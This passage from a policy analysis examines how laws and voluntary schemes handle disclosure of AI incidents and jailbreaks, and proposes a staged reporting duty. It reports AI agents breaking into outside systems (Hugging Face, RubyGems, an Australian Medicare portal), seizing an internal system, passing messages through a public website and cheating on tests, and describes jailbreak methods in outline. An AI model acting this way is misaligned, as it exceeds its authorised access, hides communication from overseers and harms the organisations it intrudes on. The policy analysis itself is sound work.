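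Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the definition covers it but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is clearer. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to send a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code expressly includes cyberattacks. That would have given OpenAI until 25 July. Commission guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that it is not binding. If a court found that the breach fell outside the Act's four outcomes, neither document could override that ruling.

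OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that it had not reported two other episodes. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems episode in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly. The Commission can challenge such an interpretation only if it learns of the incident some other way, as it did here.

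In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described this as an investigation. But in early December a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

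The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The exemption is a stronger defence for OpenAI's internal prototype, which it never intended to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, which the company did not describe as pre-release. The people who told Bloomberg about the planned proceedings said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

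Late reporting may not be the Commission's main concern. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after the breach.

### Flaws that have hurt nobody

Suppose a researcher shows a developer that a jailbreak makes its model give accurate instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The developer reproduces the result, and as far as anyone knows, no criminal has used the technique. The states' three harm categories do not apply because nobody has been injured, and the fourth does not apply because the model has not deceived its developer. None of the EU's four outcomes has occurred either. The developer could leave the jailbreak unfixed for a year without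 having to report it under any of these laws.

The same is true of most of the flaws in the earlier cases. Nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak, and the Fable 5 jailbreak would not have been reportable in California unless it had contributed to actual harm. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes a similar gap in US law generally. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, effect on investors, consumer harm or special rule for its industry.

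Near misses also go unreported. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken control of an internal system, but they had not yet compromised Hugging Face. Even if California's law had covered this, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day agents began gaining the internet access that led to that attack. An official would then have had to see the danger almost immediately, even though OpenAI's own security leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' communications.

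Arnold and Llerena object that the current tests require a company to know too much in advance. Often only an investigation can establish whether an incident involved deception or shows a greater risk of catastrophe. They would require companies to report unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures in safety or security, even when no harm has followed.

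If companies had to report every unexpected action, an agency would struggle to find the important reports among so many. OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs, and it describes cheating on tests as a common problem in all leading models. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping most reports brief, letting companies combine less urgent ones into periodic summaries, and letting regulators adjust the categories as they learn. A broad duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for problems, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for risk assessments too.

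### The email about Australia's Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

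| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |
| 19 September | By this date, the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know |

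OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after learning of the breach. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. It had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

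The tabled documents show that the address was the agency's inbox for security tip-offs from the public, not a general public inbox as Fischer and Presta describe it. It was the correct place to send an ordinary vulnerability report. Staff opened the message within 36 hours, which is reasonably quick for an unsolicited report.

OpenAI wrongly used a channel for vulnerabilities to report an incident. Its email referred to a "security vulnerability", so the agency's staff spent several days checking that the bug was real. But an intruder had already used the bug, and OpenAI knew who the intruder was. If OpenAI had said so in the first line and also sent the message to Australia's national cybersecurity agency, the report would probably have reached someone who could act that day.

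Services Australia also moved slowly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, says the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

The incident-reporting laws would not have ensured that the victim of the Medicare breach was notified. Reports go to a state emergency office under California's law and to the AI Office under the EU's, and neither law requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent broke into. The Medicare breach also involved no injury, so it would have faced the same difficulties under the states' definition as the attack on Hugging Face. The Australian government plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027. A direct duty to notify victims would address the Medicare case better than copying the American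 rules.

### Federal bills and the White House accord

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by AI, but existing rules cover some of the consequences. Merken and Scarcella explain that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states also require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The Medicare portal breach, which apparently exposed no personal records, is an example of an incident that these rules leave out.

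One bill in Congress would come closer to filling the gap by requiring AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. That requirement could cover the events of 5 July, but it would not obviously cover a jailbreak, where a person does the evading. A separate Senate proposal would let the Commerce Secretary ask companies for evidence that they are taking reasonable precautions. Neither proposal had become law by the end of November.

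In September the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed. According to Fischer and Presta, the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. An audit might uncover an incident that a company had missed or kept quiet, but that does not ensure that anyone tells the victim or a regulator. Fischer and Presta consider the accord self-governance, and two months after its release they concluded that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

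In September, OpenAI also announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour more quickly. It published further examples at the same time, so the commitment has had some effect, but OpenAI can change the framework whenever it likes.

### Who can read a filed report

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot request them. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary of the reports that does not identify companies.

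New York and Illinois have yet to handle any reports under their laws. Arnold and Llerena criticise some states, such as Illinois, for restricting what agencies may share from companies' assessments of their own internal use of AI. Those assessments may contain early signs of a national security threat that a state agency has little power to deal with. Sharing them more widely would make them more useful but would also create more copies for someone to leak or steal.

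Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive under Article 55. It also allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have suitable confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, the AI Office could warn American officials about an incident that no US law required a company to report to them.

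These protections matter more when a report is more detailed. A brief Californian report on the Hugging Face breach would have given attackers almost nothing to use. A fuller report to the AI Office in late July could have described a vulnerability in Artifactory that JFrog was still working to patch while other companies were running the program.

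## Requiring disclosure without exposing unfixed flaws

A law that requires detailed reports creates more copies of information about flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If it requires only vague reports, officials may learn too little to help anyone. The table below lists compulsory and voluntary arrangements that handle this conflict differently.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Recipient | Detail | Deadline | Limits on use | What went wrong |
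|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-216 | Anyone reports a vulnerability in a federal system | VDPO, with a copy to the FCB | Full | None fixed | Need to know, within agencies | Central database would collect unfixed flaws |
| EchoLeak | A researcher's finding | Microsoft | Full | None; at least 131 days passed | Custom only | Advisory left unclear whether similar flaws remained |
| CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreaks | Two transferable jailbreaks | Seven developers | Shared case page | 50 days for most | Custom only | One developer had 17 days' notice |
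| Anthropic's biology bounty | A universal jailbreak | Anthropic | Full | None | NDA binds the researcher | Researchers need consent to warn other developers |
| Fable 5 | Amazon's jailbreak | Anthropic, then US officials | Amazon's report | None | None published | No agreed measure of severity |
| Anthropic's reports to maintainers | A flaw its models find | The software's maintainer | Full, often with a patch | 30 or 45 days from 2027 | Custom only | Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent |
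| Cryptographic weaknesses | Two companies' own research | US government, then the public | Public does not know the algorithms | None | None published | Defenders cannot tell what to replace first |
| MAPP | A coming Microsoft patch | Selected security companies | Technical, sometimes with exploit code | 6 hours to 5 days before the patch | NDA; defensive use only | One confirmed leak; others suspected |
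| China's rules | Any vulnerability in a provider's product | MIIT, then other state bodies | Technical characteristics | 2 days | No clear bar on intelligence use | A state security office can receive unfixed flaws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited vulnerability | One national team and ENISA, then up to 26 more teams | General | 24 and 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | Need to know; no ban on intelligence use | Flaws that nobody has exploited go unreported |
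| California's SB 53 | Serious harm, or dangerous deception by a model | State emergency office | Date and brief summary | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Exempt from public records law | Hugging Face breach may not have qualified |
| Medicare portal breach | OpenAI learns of its agent's intrusion | Services Australia | Email about a "security vulnerability" | None | None | Victim waited at least 29 days |

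The voluntary arrangements often failed because someone who needed the information got it late or not at all. The main problem with the compulsory ones is timing. China's ministry hears about flaws while they are still secret, whereas California may hear only after people have been hurt. Disclosures that go badly attract more attention, so these cases are not a random sample and the table does not show how often each approach fails.

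### The argument for a legal duty

The argument for a duty to disclose depends on three claims: voluntary reporting misses serious flaws, a duty would reveal more of them, and the recipients would act on what they learned.

There is good evidence that voluntary reporting misses flaws. Schaffer and colleagues think developers probably find and quietly fix more vulnerabilities than the thousands that become public each year. A quiet fix protects the developer's users, but if the flaw is a transferable jailbreak, other companies' models stay vulnerable. OpenAI's RubyGems episode became public only because outside researchers revealed it. In *Out of Bounds*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach exposed deep flaws in AI companies' security practices and in how governments regulate them.

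Industry replies that companies share more when sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange in several directions, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body. An engineer who can ask a competitor's engineer about a strange jailbreak on the day it appears may say far more than a lawyer would approve for a filing. Laws also become outdated quickly. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that CISA officials warned against writing rules for the CVE programme that could limit its ability to adapt.

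This is a good reason to keep voluntary sharing, but it gives weaker support for relying on voluntary sharing alone. The Forum has few members and publishes no count of what they share, so outsiders cannot check how well its channel works. A duty to report could harm the channel if lawyers feared that any informal conversation might show the company knew enough to be required to report. Starting the duty only when a developer has confirmed a flaw in its own product would reduce that risk.

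So far, US agencies have mostly offered advice on this subject. In July, CISA and the NSA, with partners in Japan, Britain and the Netherlands, issued guidance on setting up disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) listed ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, including coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. Such advice helps willing companies but has little effect on those that prefer to stay quiet.

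Whether a duty would uncover more flaws depends on what it requires. Requiring every developer to open a reporting channel probably would. *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2024*, a summary by Sen. Warner's office of an earlier version of a bill now in Congress, argues that a published policy "enables and encourages good faith researchers" to report. Many AI companies still have no such policy.

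A rule that developers must report whatever they discover is less certain to work, because a company can avoid the duty by not looking for flaws. The best answer is to apply the duty first to confirmed reports from outsiders. A researcher who sends a jailbreak to a developer keeps a dated copy, so the developer cannot easily deny knowing about it. For flaws that only the developer's own staff could find, the law would also have to require minimum testing, as Arnold and Llerena propose.

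The biggest uncertainty is whether recipients would act. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source maintainers have no known patch, and Services Australia took days to recognise an intrusion by an AI agent. SC Media notes that Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, though they think it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

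If officials are slow, an alternative is to publish every flaw promptly. All defenders then learn of it at the same time, thieves and spies have no secret list to read, and the developer cannot stall. The threat of publication also gives companies a reason to treat researchers well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as an example of what can happen when a company makes legal threats or breaks its commitments.

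Publishing a flaw quickly works well when several people have already found it and users can protect themselves, as with many of the AI-found bugs in the Linux kernel. It works badly for a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to give instructions for making a pathogen, because publishing the jailbreak prompt helps attackers and gives nobody else a way to protect themselves. The argument for publication is therefore a good objection to sending full details to officials who have no use for them, but not to a duty to share those details only with people who can repair the flaw or test the repair.

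### What a duty could expose

An attacker who steals the report store gets every unfixed flaw in it. To limit the damage, the government could keep a register of case numbers, products and severity levels, and leave working prompts and exploit code with the developers. In an emergency, officials would then have to wait for a developer to send the details, or manage without them if the developer refused. Officials would also struggle to spot duplicates from the register alone, because two wordings of the same jailbreak can look unrelated until someone runs both.

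A law could ban agencies from using vulnerability reports for intelligence gathering or attacks, and require a log of everyone who opens one. CISA's directive already keeps the reports that civilian agencies receive out of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but the government could change that directive without new legislation. A statutory ban would deprive intelligence agencies of some opportunities. It would also complicate any role for the NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence but employs some of the people best able to judge a dangerous flaw. The public would have little way to check whether agencies obeyed the ban.

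An advisory can reveal an exploit even if it omits the code. Anthropic's Mythos Preview has written browser exploits from public patches, and a detailed advisory can provide similar clues. Before publication, a tester who has never seen the original attack could try to reconstruct it from the draft with the help of a capable AI model. If the tester succeeds, the authors should remove detail from the draft. This takes time, and the less detailed advisory makes it harder for other developers to recognise the same flaw in their own products.

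Someone could pose as a developer's security team to collect other people's jailbreaks, or as an official to demand details from a developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearinghouse to verify the identity of everyone who submits a report. That would discourage hoaxes, but it would deny reporters the anonymity that CISA's directive guarantees to people who report flaws in federal systems. An employee reporting a flaw at their own company may need that anonymity. Verifying recipients is more important, because an impostor who only sends reports learns very little. However, a small developer that had not yet been verified would receive urgent details late.

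AI has made it easy to write plausible reports, so an attacker could send thousands of false ones to bury a real one. Gold Eagle has automated some of the checking. It validates AI-assisted reports and removes duplicates, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. An intake office for AI flaws could also ask for a log of 20 attempts and the number that succeeded. That would filter out many false reports, but it would also turn away members of the public who saw one alarming answer and could not reproduce it.

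Finally, fear of liability could stop developers from recording flaws, because a written report may help someone prove negligence. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but still let them obtain the logs and test results behind it. Injured people would then lose a dated admission that the company knew of the danger, and they would lose much more under a broader liability shield. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI, and later backed away from it. An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

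### The effect of adding recipients

Suppose each organisation that holds details of unfixed flaws has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is then 1 − 0.99^n. This is about 3 per cent for 3 organisations and about 24 per cent for 27, the number of national teams that can receive an EU report.

The 1 per cent rate is invented, and real leaks are unlikely to be fully independent. If all 27 teams used the same email software, one vulnerability in it could expose several of them at once. Such clustering makes the chance of at least one leak lower than 24 per cent. But if the teams also share a reporting platform, that adds a target the formula leaves out.

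The yearly figure suits offices that always hold details of some unfixed flaws. For a single flaw under a 90-day embargo, the chance that at least one of 27 recipients leaks it is about 6.5 per cent at the same rate.

Sending most recipients only a warning reduces the expected loss. If leaked reproduction details cause 100 units of damage and a leaked warning causes 5, giving all 27 organisations the details leads to an expected loss of about 24 units per year. If 3 organisations receive the details and the other 24 receive a warning, the yearly chance that the details leak is about 3 per cent, and the chance that at least one warning leaks is about 21 per cent. If a leaked warning counts only when the details stay secret, the expected loss is 0.030 × 100 + 0.970 × 0.214 × 5, or about 4 units per year.

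| Arrangement | Expected loss if a leaked warning costs 5 | Expected loss if it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 hold the details | 24 | 24 |
| 3 hold the details, 24 hold a warning | 4 | 13 |

The second column of losses is closer to a case where the warning reveals most of the attack, such as "This model answers biology questions if the user writes them as a poem." A safer warning would name the model and the kind of harm but not the method. The 24 organisations that receive it could not test their own systems for the flaw, so it suits recipients whose job is to warn others or to limit how their staff use the product.

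### A staged duty built on SP 800-216

Some of SP 800-216's recommendations point towards a duty to disclose in stages, although the document does not divide reports into stages and does not bind AI developers. It recommends restricting unpublished details to people with a need to know, and it accepts that an agency may have to send users a series of early messages while it develops a full solution.

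A law could extend these ideas to AI. Once a developer had confirmed a serious flaw, disclosure would proceed in three steps:

1. **Notice that the flaw exists.** Within three business days, the developer tells a coordinating body which product is affected, what kind of harm could follow and whether anyone is known to have exploited the flaw. It also tells any organisation that the flaw has already harmed. The notice does not describe the method.
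2. **Severity and mitigation.** Within seven days, the coordinating body sends a severity rating and protective advice to organisations that use the product, and to other developers whose models may have the same flaw.
3. **Reproduction details.** The developer sends the working attack to other developers that must fix the flaw and to one independent tester, who checks both the severity rating and the repair. The coordinating body's register never contains it.

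The three-day and seven-day limits come from CISA's targets for acknowledging and assessing reports to federal agencies, and they might be too short for a small company. CISA's 90-day target could be the deadline for a public advisory. The developer would have to publish by then even if the attack still sometimes worked, but could leave out the prompt. Without a deadline, an AI flaw that nobody can completely fix could stay secret indefinitely. If criminals were already using the flaw, the developer and the coordinating body would have to complete all three steps at once.

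If a jailbreak made a hosted model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the initial notice would name the model and mention biological harm. The next message might report that the jailbreak worked in 12 of 20 attempts and advise companies that offer the model to the public to restrict biology questions for now. A competitor whose model might be vulnerable would name a security contact and receive the prompt. The independent tester would run the prompt and reworded versions of it before and after the repair. A hospital that used the model to summarise letters would get the advice but never the prompt, because it could not retrain the model.

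The law would also have to define a serious flaw. For agents, NIST, NSA and CISA offer a definition of an "SI control incident" ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for advanced AI). In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. This definition does not require injury or harm to an outsider, so it would have covered OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal system.

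However, the three agencies treat an action caused by an attacker's prompt injection as an instructed action. A duty based only on their definition would not cover EchoLeak or most jailbreaks, in which a person asks for the harmful output. Those flaws need a separate trigger, such as a minimum level on an agreed severity scale.

NIST does not appear to be planning such an extension of SP 800-216. In November its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed areas for future work, including an update to SP 800-61, NIST's guideline on responding to security incidents, and work on sharing information about AI incidents. It did not mention SP 800-216.

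### Purchasing rules that could impose the duty

The government could impose disclosure rules on its suppliers without regulating the whole AI industry. The IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act already does this to a limited extent. Its purchasing ban could put pressure on the maker of a security camera with a built-in model, but Congress would have to amend the Act to cover chatbots and hosted models.

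Agencies often get hosted models as cloud services, and FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, has new rules on vulnerability disclosure. Federal News Network's commentary *What software vendors need to know about the new FedRAMP rules* (2026) predicts that companies with the best evidence will do better than those with the fewest findings. If so, the rules will reward companies for documenting flaws, while fear of lawsuits discourages it.

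Other contracting rules for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified government information are nearly complete. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that contractors will have to adopt strict NIST cybersecurity standards and report breaches within 72 hours. Like the state AI laws, these rules require reporting only after something has gone wrong.

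The *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would go further by requiring contractors to adopt a vulnerability disclosure policy consistent with the NIST guidelines that the IoT Act required. It would cover contractors whose contracts meet or exceed the limit for simplified purchasing rules, and any contractor that runs a federal information system for an agency. An agency could waive the requirement for national security or research purposes, but would have to explain the waiver to Congress within 30 days.

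Many AI companies have no reporting channel, and the bill would be most useful for those that sell to the government. But it would require them only to receive reports about systems they own or control while performing the contract, not to warn other developers or notify an agency. The bill concerns security vulnerabilities, so a supplier could probably still exclude jailbreaks. The changes would be slow, because the White House budget office would have 180 days to recommend contract language, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would then have another 180 days to act.

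The House passed the bill on 3 March 2025. CongressDocket, a site that tracks legislation, lists no action since the Senate received it the next day. According to CyberScoop's *Senators take another swing at vulnerability disclosure policy bill for federal contractors*, Mark Warner and James Lankford then reintroduced a Senate version, after an earlier one cleared committee in November 2024 but did not become law. The Senate does not appear to have voted on either current bill. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

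### Proposals for a body to receive the reports

Someone still has to assess the reports that a purchasing rule can require from companies. In June, Hayum proposed in his CNAS article that CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) and the NSA set up a standing process for handling jailbreak reports. They would receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models, assess the severity and share the results across the government. They would also meet model developers every month to compare the current state of attacks and defences.

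This process would have helped most in the Fable 5 case, where officials restricted a model without any publicly known test of the jailbreak. It could also supply the independent tester that a staged duty needs. But Hayum does not propose requiring developers to submit reports. Under the plan, CAISI and the NSA would also "authorize public disclosure". If researchers needed that authorisation to publish, the process would resemble China's rule requiring finders to go through the authorities before publishing an unfixed vulnerability. It would be safer to let the agencies ask for a short delay, after which the researcher could publish a general description.

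The government does not appear to have adopted the plan. It has built some of the necessary expertise, since CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced AI. Researchers and developers could not challenge a severity rating if its criteria were secret.

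Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give the job to an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale, coordinate repairs and publication, and reward and credit the people who reported. Its embargoes would be limited, so no developer could suppress a finding indefinitely. The participating developers would pay for the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish how often researchers jailbreak each model, how serious the jailbreaks are and how long repairs take, so customers could compare companies without seeing the prompts.

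The clearinghouse would be more independent of the intelligence agencies than a process the NSA helped to run, but it could depend heavily on money from the companies it graded. It would also be an attractive target for thieves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it host shared collections of jailbreaks so that developers can train their filters on them, and thieves would want those collections as much as the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that it notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It could still do so under a staged duty, but the government bodies would receive only the severity rating and advice unless they had to test the flaw.

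Nobody has set up this clearinghouse. FLARE-AI and CERT/CC already do parts of its work, but neither can compel a developer to take part. Gold Eagle has government backing and, according to the White House (2026), has begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities, but it is voluntary and does not cover flaws in AI models. Extending it to jailbreaks would be quicker than creating a new organisation. However, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, so researchers who distrust the government would have little reason to prefer it to CERT/CC.
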